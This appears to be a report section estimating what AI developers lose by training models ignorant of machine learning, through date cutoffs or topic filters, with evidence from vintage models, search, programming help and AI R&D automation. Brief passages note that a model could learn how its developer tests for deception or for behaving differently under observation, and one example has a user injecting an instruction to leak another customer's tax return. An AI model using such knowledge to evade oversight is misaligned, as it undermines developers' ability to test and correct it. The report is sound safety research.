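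Other studies also find a gradual decline. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports a roughly linear loss per year for every task and model size it covers, though the loss is clearer in some tasks, such as classifying political affiliation. In medicine, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are worse at picking the current recommendation when the guideline is newer. Accuracy fell roughly linearly, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. A likely reason is that people take years to cite and repeat a new guideline online. If so, a cutoff at the end of 2016 would also weaken a model's knowledge of 2014 and 2015, because it would exclude most of what people later wrote about those years.

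A date limit on pretraining alone will not keep later knowledge out. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests where a model's knowledge of events runs out, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different training stages add knowledge from different periods. The measured cutoffs were months, and sometimes years, away from the ones companies declared.

A model trained on filtered text can still be kept up to date. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated 3-billion-parameter models month by month on 114 successive collections of web text, from May 2013 to July 2024. When they mixed older text into each update, the models predicted web text almost as well as a series retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. A developer could filter each month's text and train the model on what remains. The filter would also need updating, because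 a blocklist written in January won't contain the name of an AI product launched in March.

Li and colleagues also found that the value of old text depends on the subject. Mixing it in helped with mathematics, which changes slowly, but could hurt on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. A mathematics tutor with a 2016 cutoff might lose very little, while a programming assistant would often recommend outdated libraries.

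### A model from 1930

The most extreme date cutoffs produce vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others, including Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The vintage model talkie is the most useful for measuring capability cost, because Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) also trained a modern model for comparison. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

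The resulting model, talkie, has no knowledge of electronic computers or language models. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes some of its answers. Asked about 2026, talkie described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days and a Europe of a billion people. It also described a second world war as unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away."

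The modern twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, but it learned from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy tasks, but worse on knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions were impossible for a model whose knowledge stops at 1930. Removing these roughly halved the gap, but talkie still did worse on average.

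Some of the remaining gap may come from the text itself. Every page in talkie's corpus began on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, especially on complicated layouts and poor scans. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For a given amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. FineWeb's text was digital from the start, so the comparison with the twin reflects transcription errors as well as the age of the text. The old corpus also covers different subjects. A developer who set the cutoff at 2016 would have clean text on much the same range of subjects as today's web, and would probably lose much less capability.

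The style of the test questions matters too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie alongside TypewriterLM, their own model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from before 1914. One of their tests was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday passage. They made a second version limited to timeless subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life, and a third in which an AI model rewrote passages from the second in 1800s prose. Someone baking cookies in the second version, for example, might bake biscuits at the hearth in the third.

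| Model | Original test | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern subjects changed little, but rewriting the passages cut Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. Most of Qwen3-4B's advantage on this test seems to come from familiarity with modern prose. Users write in modern prose, so losing that familiarity is a real drawback of an early cutoff. The drawback comes from the cutoff rather than from ignorance about AI, so a topic filter would avoid it.

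Talkie isn't especially accurate about its own period either. Luo and colleagues asked it about 719 historical events from before its cutoff. After post-training, it gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of them. The second-best vintage model did so for 6.2% of the events before its own cutoff.

The supply of old text may also limit how capable such a model can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. By comparison, FineWeb alone has 15 trillion tokens of English.

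### Teaching talkie to program

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program from examples in the prompt. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt worked.

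The vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code in training. The vintage models' correct solutions were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small edits to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The team thought this suggested that Talkie understood inverse functions.

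This is much less than the biology-filtered models achieved in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, where a summary in the prompt nearly made up for the missing knowledge. Those models had still been trained on plenty of ordinary biology, whereas talkie had no background in computing. In-context information seems to work well when it fills a gap in a subject the model otherwise knows, and badly when the whole subject is missing. This favours a topic filter over an early date cutoff, provided the filter leaves neighbouring subjects in place.

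### Why dates leak

A date cutoff is hard to enforce because recorded dates are unreliable. A library catalogue may give the wrong year, and a book from 1925 may carry an introduction or footnotes from a later edition. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training corpus with a classifier that detects words and phrases from after 1930. Even so, an early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The final version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

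TypewriterLM had some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to their largest collection, which recorded a journal under the year of its first issue, so later volumes of any journal founded before 1914 could pass the filter. Such leaks were rare in their test, where even the leakiest model gave correct information beyond the question in at most 0.9% of its answers about events after the cutoff. But the vintage models also recall most events before their cutoffs badly, so a low score doesn't prove that later text is absent from their training data.

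Post-training is another source of later knowledge. Levine and colleagues built talkie's example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides instead of using modern ones. But they then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. A developer who wants an ML-ignorant model would have a similar problem if a model that knows about ML graded its answers or wrote its examples.

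### Can search supply what training left out?

An assistant with a search engine can look up recent news, and a good article in the prompt gives a model most of what it needs to answer a question about it. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a test with questions about news events that were not in the models' training text. When the models could retrieve passages from a collection of articles, accuracy was often above 80%. With the full article in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, usually scored above 93%. The difference is largely because retrieval sometimes finds the wrong passage or only part of the right one.

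A slightly outdated model can also interpret fresh news. Yan and colleagues had each of their yearly models rate the following year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, using about 61,000 headlines in total. When the models' rating was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher on average, compared with 0.295 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger model whose training data had no date limit. The gap between training text and headline was never more than about a year, so the result doesn't show how well a model would perform after ten years.

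*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) covered a longer period. The researchers generated 31,510 questions from daily news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, and models had to predict something each article reported. Without outside information, average performance fell over the five years by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and by 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Access to an archive of earlier articles raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time. When the researchers supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy was about 90%.

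The continuing decline may mean that a model needs up-to-date background to make good use of new articles. But these were forecasting questions whose answers weren't in the archive. A question about what happened yesterday is easier, because a search engine can usually find an article with the answer. The results are therefore more discouraging for users who want analysis or forecasts than for those who want facts.

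Search also helps only if the model uses it when needed. An informed model may recognise that a question is about a recent product, while an ignorant one may take the product's name for something familiar. In a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported asking talkie to generate an SVG (a picture written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that one "was generated in 1860" and described the bird's posture on the saddle. *LLMLagBench* found that smaller models are less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff and more likely to make up an answer. A developer could have the model search before every factual answer, but the user would wait longer and the developer would pay for the model to read several pages each time. An informed model would need to search less often.

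The larger difficulty for an ML-ignorant model is that search reintroduces news about AI. If a user asks why electricity demand is rising, many of the relevant articles will explain that AI companies are building data centres. The developer can either let the model read these articles, so that it knows about AI companies for the rest of the conversation, or filter them out and lose recent information that search was meant to provide.

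Letting the articles through is less risky than training on them. The model reads a few pages instead of millions, it normally loses the knowledge when the conversation ends, and the developer can keep a record of what it read. These differences offer some protection in a short conversation about electricity prices, but less when an agent works for days with open access to the web, because it might come across an account of how its developer tests for deception.

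Search therefore undermines the filter more at some grades of ignorance than at others. At the narrow grade, the developer can block pages about safety tests and oversight methods, and few users with questions about electricity, chip exports or careers would notice. At the middle grade, the developer would have to block much of the business news.

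## Losing ground in programming help

Programming is among the most common uses of AI assistants. Programmers look things up all day, so there is some reason to hope that in-context information can replace what the filter removed. Most programming has no obvious connection with machine learning, but some ordinary software now calls a language model, and some programmers train models themselves. How much a developer would lose depends on how common these kinds of work are and how badly an ML-ignorant model would do at each.

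### Three requests from one company

Suppose an accounting firm runs a website where people fill in their tax returns, and its programmers ask an ML-ignorant model for help.

The first task is to fix a web form that records an income of 1 when a customer types "1,250". The code uses a JavaScript function that stops reading at the first character that can't belong to a number, in this case the comma. The model has to find the line, remove commas before converting the text, reject anything that still isn't a number, and write a test with a few awkward amounts. This requires knowledge of JavaScript and web forms, which a filter at the middle grade should leave mostly intact. The model might need this year's rounding rules in its prompt, but so might an informed model.

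Next, the firm wants a support chatbot that answers customers' questions by sending them to a company that runs a language model. The ignorant model could write most of this program, including the chat window, the login, the code that sends a request and waits for the reply, and the database of past conversations. With the provider's documentation in the prompt, it could also get the address, the field names and the error codes right.

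Its mistakes would involve facts that documentation may mention only briefly because most readers already know them. For example, the simplest model services keep no memory between requests, so the program has to send the whole conversation with each one. Suppose the firm's instructions and help pages take up 6,000 tokens, each question and answer adds 500, and the service accepts at most 16,000 tokens per request. The chatbot will pass every short test but fail when a customer asks a twenty-first question. The bill will also be higher than expected, because the first twenty requests grow steadily from 6,500 to 16,000 tokens and total 225,000. A programmer who thinks the service remembers the conversation would expect to pay for 16,000.

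The ignorant model may also trust the service too much. It may write tests that expect an exact sentence, although the wording can change from one run to the next. It may treat a tax deduction the service invented as though it came from a database. If the chatbot can read customer records, the model may not foresee that a user might type an instruction to reveal another person's tax return. A good guide to building chatbots would cover all of these problems, and a model with the guide in its prompt might avoid them, but someone would first have to realise that the model needs the guide.

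Finally, the firm wants to fine-tune a small model, which means training an existing model further on a limited set of examples, in this case 5,000 of the firm's support conversations. The ignorant model can write code that reads the files, removes names and account numbers, and starts the job on a rented machine. It could also adapt the working script that documentation often includes.

The filtered model would lack a way to tell whether the training went well. If the script trains on the customers' messages as well as the staff's replies, the finished model may start asking questions instead of answering them. If the same conversation is in both the training examples and the test set, the test score will be too high. If training runs for too long, the model may memorise the 5,000 conversations and get worse at new ones. None of these mistakes produces an error message. The user is asking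 for judgement about the subject that the filter removed, and a software library's reference page doesn't provide much of that.

### How common each kind of work is

Several counts are relevant here, but they measure different things. Anthropic's Economic Index is based on how people use its Claude models. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations by the occupation whose workers normally do the task, and the June edition (Anthropic, 2026) also sorts them by what Claude produced. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) uses WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. *Industries* (2026), a page of preview data on coding agents, sorts the code changes that agents submitted by industry. *Octoverse* (2025) is the yearly report from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

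| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on Claude.ai about computer and mathematical tasks | February 2026 | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork conversations that mainly produced code or technical work | Spring 2026 | About 17% |
| WildChat conversations in which a reply contained labelled code | April 2023 to July 2025 | 18.4% |
| WildChat coding conversations about training models or deploying AI bots | April 2023 to July 2025 | 8.7% |
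| Code changes by agents in projects identified as AI or machine learning | October 2026 | About 8% |
| New public GitHub projects that use a software kit for calling language models | Year to August 2025 | About 1% |

The two Anthropic figures differ partly because a conversation in which Claude explains an error message can count as a computer task in one and as an explanation in the other. Both leave out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so they understate programming, and increasingly so as programmers move to tools that reach Claude through its API (the interface that other programs use). According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai after August 2025 and rose by 14% in the API.

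The most useful figure for an ML-ignorant model is the 8.7% of coding conversations that were about machine learning, the second most common topic after web design at 9.6%. But this figure combines two of the accounting firm's requests. Some users wanted to set up training in PyTorch or Keras, two libraries for building neural networks, while others wanted to send requests to a model service and handle the replies. Zhong and colleagues don't report the number of each. They also warn that the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, whose visitors are probably more technical than most. This may well inflate the share for machine learning. On the other hand, the data stop in July 2025, and adding a language model to a product has probably become more common since.

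The 8% from *Industries* is close to this, but partly by coincidence. Only 21.1% of the sampled changes could be assigned to an industry, and 38% of those were in AI and machine learning, which gives 8% of the whole sample. Some of the unassigned changes must concern AI too, and counting them would raise the figure. But many of the assigned ones probably need no knowledge of machine learning, since AI companies also need ordinary work such as fixing a form on a website, and excluding those would lower it.

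Roughly 0.9% of new public projects on GitHub use a kit for calling language models. GitHub counted 1.1 million public projects that use such a kit, of which 693,867 were less than a year old. Programmers created over 121 million projects in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, and 63% of all projects on the site were public, according to faun.dev. If the same share of new projects were public, there were about 76 million of them, and 693,867 is 0.9% of that. Many GitHub projects are exercises, copies or abandoned experiments, so the share among software that people use is probably several times higher. The count also misses programs that call a model without a kit.

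ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), reports that GitHub sorted a sample of public projects by industry and checked whether they mentioned AI. More than 40% did in health care, agriculture, mining and administrative services, and about 25% did in construction. A mention could refer to a chatbot in the product or to an AI agent that helped write the code, so these figures can't show how many hospitals' programs call a language model. But a filter that discarded every project that mentions AI would remove about two fifths of the public projects in some industries, and much of their code probably does ordinary work.

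Together, these suggest that about a tenth of programming requests involve machine learning or model services, though the share could be considerably higher or lower.

### Subjects that share code with machine learning

Because machine learning overlaps with statistics and scientific computing, the filter would also affect programmers who have no interest in AI.

The overlap between machine learning and other programming is clearest in Python. Astronomers and insurance analysts use NumPy, a library for arithmetic on large tables of numbers, as do people who train models. Logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, appears in both statistics textbooks and introductory machine-learning courses. A hospital analyst who wants to know which patients are likely to return within a month could find the method in either. The filter has to keep or remove each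 tutorial on tools and methods like these. If it removes them, the model gets worse at statistics. If it keeps them, the model learns how to fit parameters to data by reducing an error, which is most of what it needs to understand how developers train a neural network.

Some numerical tricks also belong to both machine learning and general programming. One request that Zhong and colleagues mention is for help with gradient scaling in PyTorch. During training, the program uses gradients to calculate how much to change each parameter. To save memory, programmers often store gradients as 16-bit numbers, which can't represent anything much smaller than 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 turns into zero and the parameter doesn't change. The remedy is to multiply the error by a large number such as 65,536 before computing the gradients, which raises this one to about 0.00066, and then divide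 the gradients by the same number before changing the parameters. A model capable of numerical computing would understand both the problem and the remedy once someone explained what a gradient was for. But programmers in other fields write about 16-bit arithmetic less often, so removing the machine-learning text might leave few good examples of it in the training data.

GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, raise the same difficulty. Weather simulations and neural networks both multiply large matrices, and they use much the same code to do it quickly. A lot of recent writing about fast GPU code comes from people who work on AI. A filter could keep the older material on graphics and physics, but the model's advice would then suit older chips.

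A word list would be a particularly bad way to filter programming text, because programmers use many machine learning terms to mean other things. A token is often a login credential, an epoch is the date from which a computer counts time, a kernel is the core of an operating system, and inference can mean working out the type of a variable. A classifier could usually tell these meanings apart, but pages that belong to both subjects would need token-level filtering.

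The neighbouring subjects may matter more than machine learning itself, because more people work in them. Anthropic (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. *Seven Months In* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that the share of sessions for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to about 20% over that period, while debugging fell from 33% to 19%. The share is higher among researchers. In another Anthropic study, which covered scientific research, data analysis alone made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). If data work makes up 15% of programming requests and an imprecise filter makes the model fail at an extra 5% of them, the developer loses about as much as if the model failed at an extra 20% of requests in a subject that makes up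 4%.

Some web programming falls into the same category. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 14,000 coding conversations and counted the frameworks (ready-made foundations for a program) in them. React was the most common, with 2,729 appearances, while Streamlit had 1,254 and Gradio had 915. Streamlit and Gradio turn a short Python script into a web page, and many public examples use them to demonstrate a machine-learning model. A user who wants a page of sales charts needs no machine learning, but the filter may have removed many of the examples that would have taught the model to build that page.

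### Old habits and new libraries

Filtering could also make a model's programming knowledge more dated. As libraries change, their maintainers mark old functions as "deprecated", meaning that programmers should stop using them. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) reports that every model tested sometimes completed code with a deprecated function. The likely cause is the training text. The open-source projects examined in the study contained 9,022 uses of the old functions and 19,103 uses of their replacements, and a model trained on such code learns both. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but open-source code still contains deprecated functions.

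A topic filter could shift that balance because recent code is more likely to mention AI than code from ten years ago, so a filter for AI text will tend to remove a larger share of the new uses than of the old ones. As a made-up example, if it removed half of the 19,103 new uses and a tenth of the 9,022 old ones, the share of old uses would rise from 32% to 46%. A filter that worked function by function would do much less damage, but a developer who filters code should still check the age of the remaining examples as well as their number.

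The obvious remedy for this is to put documentation in the prompt, since the current manual page gives the current function's name. An ML-ignorant model knows programming well, so it should be able to use documentation when working on the accounting firm's chatbot. In this it should be closer to the biology-filtered models, which made good use of a summary in the prompt, than to talkie, which learned little from example programs. The fine-tuning script is somewhere in between, because the model would know the language, the mathematics and the machines but not why things are done a certain way.

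However, coding agents would have to work differently to benefit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on public projects. Reading files made up 14.7% of the agents' roughly 2 million actions, while searching the web or opening a web page made up 0.3%, or about two lookups for every five sessions. Some agents will have found documentation in other ways, such as in the project's own files or through add-on tools. The programmers had also agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Still, current agents seem to work mostly from the code in front of them and what they learned in training. An ML-ignorant agent would need to look things up much more often, at least for projects that use AI.

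Users also ask for more than code. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that 39.6% of the software dialogues in its data were questions about development knowledge and 32.3% were requests for code. Most of the knowledge questions were about subjects such as system design and databases rather than a particular piece of code. Documentation helps less with these questions because the user is often trying to find out which tool to use.

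Suppose the accounting firm asks how to sort 50,000 written complaints into twenty categories. An informed model would probably suggest sending each complaint to a language model, testing the results on a few hundred that a person has sorted, and estimating the price. An ignorant model would write a long list of keyword rules. The rules would run and sort many complaints correctly, so the firm might never learn that it had missed a better method. Neither the firm nor the model would know to ask for the documentation that could correct this. This kind of loss is hard to measure because the request doesn't mention machine learning, and a topic count like the one in WildChat would probably put the request under another topic.

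A developer could reduce the problem by giving the model a short standard guide whenever a task might call for a model service. The guide could describe a remote service that accepts text, returns text, forgets everything between requests, and is sometimes wrong. It wouldn't need to explain how the service was built or which companies sell it. This would cover much of what the chatbot requires while revealing less than the provider's own documentation. But a capable model also accepts and returns text, so it might well infer from the guide that it is the same kind of system.

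The model would learn a good deal from the code in any case, because a programming agent has to read the project it is working on. A project with a chatbot in it contains the provider's name, the chatbot's instructions and perhaps notes addressed to AI agents. At the middle grade, then, the developer would have to either refuse such work or accept that the model learns some of what the filter removed whenever it works on this sort of software.

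### A rough estimate of the loss

We can turn all this into a range for the loss, though the inputs are guesses. The loss is the share of programming requests that an informed model would complete properly and an ignorant one would not. To estimate it, we multiply each kind of work's share of requests by the increase in failure rate that ignorance causes there, then add up the results.

The table does this for the middle grade. The favourable case assumes a precise filter and good documentation in the prompt, and the unfavourable case assumes a crude filter and no documentation. Model services and machine learning together make up 10% of requests, slightly more than in WildChat, to allow for growth since mid-2025.

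| Kind of work | Assumed share of requests | Extra failures, favourable | Extra failures, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, such as the tax form | 75% | 0% | 1% |
| Data analysis, statistics and numerical code | 15% | 1% | 5% |
| Software that calls a model, such as the chatbot | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| Machine learning itself, such as the fine-tuning script | 4% | 40% | 80% |
| All programming requests | 100% | 2.4% | 7.1% |

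A reasonable estimate is that the middle grade would lose 2% to 7% of programming requests. The estimate depends most on how much of the work involves AI. If model services and machine learning both doubled their shares, and ordinary software's share shrank to match, the loss would rise to between 5% and 13%. The percentage of revenue lost could also be larger than the percentage of requests, because the lost conversations may be longer than average. In WildChat, conversations about machine learning were longer than those on most other common topics, and in the June edition of its index, Anthropic found that conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation.

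At the narrow grade, the model keeps technical machine learning, so it could still build the chatbot and do the fine-tuning. It might be worse at testing the chatbot and the fine-tuned model, because the text on how to check whether a chatbot follows hidden instructions, leaks data or behaves differently under observation overlaps with the text on how AI developers test their own models. If a tenth of the work on model services and machine learning is such testing, and the ignorant model fails at half of it, the loss is 0.5% of programming requests. A careful filter could bring the loss close to zero, so an estimate of 0% to 0.5% seems fair.

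Neither range describes every customer. A firm that maintains payroll software might notice nothing at the middle grade, while a company that builds chatbots would fall in the 10% to 40% row for much of its work. People who train models for a living would be hit hardest, including the AI developers' own engineers. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026).

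## Losing AI research and its automation

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, a practice called AI R&D automation. An ML-ignorant model should do worse at this than at any other kind of work, because the filter removes the subject of the research from its training data. But the research also involves a lot of ordinary engineering and statistics, which the filter should mostly keep.

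### One experiment, step by step

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of researchers at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. To see what such tasks require, suppose a team wants to know whether a small language model learns addition better from examples with the answers written backwards, with the units digit first.

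The question arises because language models write from left to right. In 478 + 356 = 834, the first digit of the answer depends on carries from the other columns, so the model has to work out the whole sum before it writes anything. If it writes the answer backwards, as 438, each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the one before. An ignorant model could follow this argument once someone explained how language models write. But choosing a question depends almost entirely on knowledge of the field, and an ignorant model would have no reason to think of this one and would not know whether anyone had already answered it.

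The team plans two groups of models that differ only in the order of the digits. It repeats each training run from different random starting values and tests the models on sums they haven't seen. Controls, repetition and fresh test material are standard in every experimental science, so a model that knows nothing about machine learning should still know about them. Machine learning experiments have additional pitfalls. The program that cuts text into tokens may treat "834" as one token and "438" as two, so reversing the digits would also change the number of tokens. The two groups may also learn best at different learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters), so using the same rate for both could favour one group.

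Writing and running the code is mostly general programming, except for writing the training script and judging whether a run is healthy. Much of the trouble at large companies has little to do with machine learning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days. A model that knew nothing about machine learning but understood computer systems well might have found the flag too, since the same method works on any program.

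The team may then want to make the code faster so that it can do more runs. This takes an understanding of how chips move data, and enough algebra to tell when two calculations give the same result. Machine-learning knowledge helps with shortcuts that change the result slightly, because these depend on how much imprecision a network can tolerate. A model without that knowledge could make up for some of the gap by trial and error, since it can time the code and check its output right after each change.

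Interpreting the results is harder without knowing the field. Suppose the models trained on ordinary answers solve 62%, 71% and 58% of the test sums in three runs, and the models trained on reversed answers solve 75%, 69% and 78%. The averages are about 64% and 74%. Someone who knows only statistics could see that the two sets of scores overlap and that three runs each is not many. A machine-learning researcher would also ask whether the lower-scoring models had not trained for long enough, and whether the difference would persist in a model a hundred times larger.

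A model that knows nothing about machine learning can write the clear prose and make the honest charts that an AI research paper needs, but it can't describe earlier work or anticipate what expert readers will doubt.

### What the developers report

The companies' own figures suggest that models now do a large share of the middle steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

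Anthropic followed with an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The table gives the main figures, which the developers measured themselves.

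| What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged into Anthropic's production software that its records attribute to Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| How much faster Claude made a fixed piece of code that trains a small model, May 2025 and April 2026 | About 3 times, then about 52 times | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Mint |
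| Agents' working time for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 workdays | OpenAI |
| Successful agent tasks at OpenAI, of a size that takes a person 4 to 8 hours, in which someone had to step in at least once, 2026 | Over half | OpenAI |

Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison with people is more useful. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster, so on this narrow task Claude went from somewhat below that fourfold speed-up to far above it in eleven months.

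Claude's share rose quickly to 26%. Mint reports that it was under 1% in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives 1% in March. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached level 5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, so it measures who did the work, not how much that work contributed to a better model.

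OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has dropped its sessions to work on other improvements. These observations fit Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found across 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

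That study also found that Claude does more work per instruction when the person instructing it knows the subject well. An expert could therefore supply some of the knowledge that an ignorant model lacks, but would have to spend time explaining things an informed model already knows.

It is less clear how much faster research has become overall. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is sceptical of such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, it cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that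 AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### Where informed models still fall short

A model that knows nothing about machine learning can't lose an ability that informed models don't have, so the capability lost also depends on what the best research agents still get wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by giving agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

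Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of hours of GPU experiments and repairing four rented machines that kept crashing. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours, but settled on a single method after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

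A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, though it found better data. Two projects are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and newer models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. Still, a reviewer would not have had to be especially strict to reject these papers, since they ran over the page limit and one had no charts in its main text.

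Anthropic's results look much better because the tasks had a score that the agents could raise. In one project, the agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

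Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

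A developer whose models knew nothing about machine learning would therefore lose little help with choosing questions and deciding when to give up on an approach, since people currently do most of this. The developer would lose more help with literature reviews and first hypotheses, the two things the reviewers liked, and with the large amount of machine-learning code that models now write.

### How the loss adds up

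None of these tests removed the agents' knowledge of machine learning, so the effect of removing it has to be estimated from the individual steps of a research project. The table uses invented numbers for a project that would take a researcher 100 days without AI. The informed model's total is consistent with a company where AI makes research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The ignorant model is of the middle grade and gets no machine-learning papers to read.

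| Step | Days without AI | With an informed model | With an ignorant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Designing the experiment | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Writing and running code | 40 | 14 | 24 |
| Speeding it up | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Reading the results | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Writing up | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 77 |
| Speed compared with no AI | 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

On these numbers, the project takes 40% longer with the ignorant model than with the informed one. This is a much larger loss than the 2% to 7% estimated for programming in general, but the ignorant model still helps, mostly with code.

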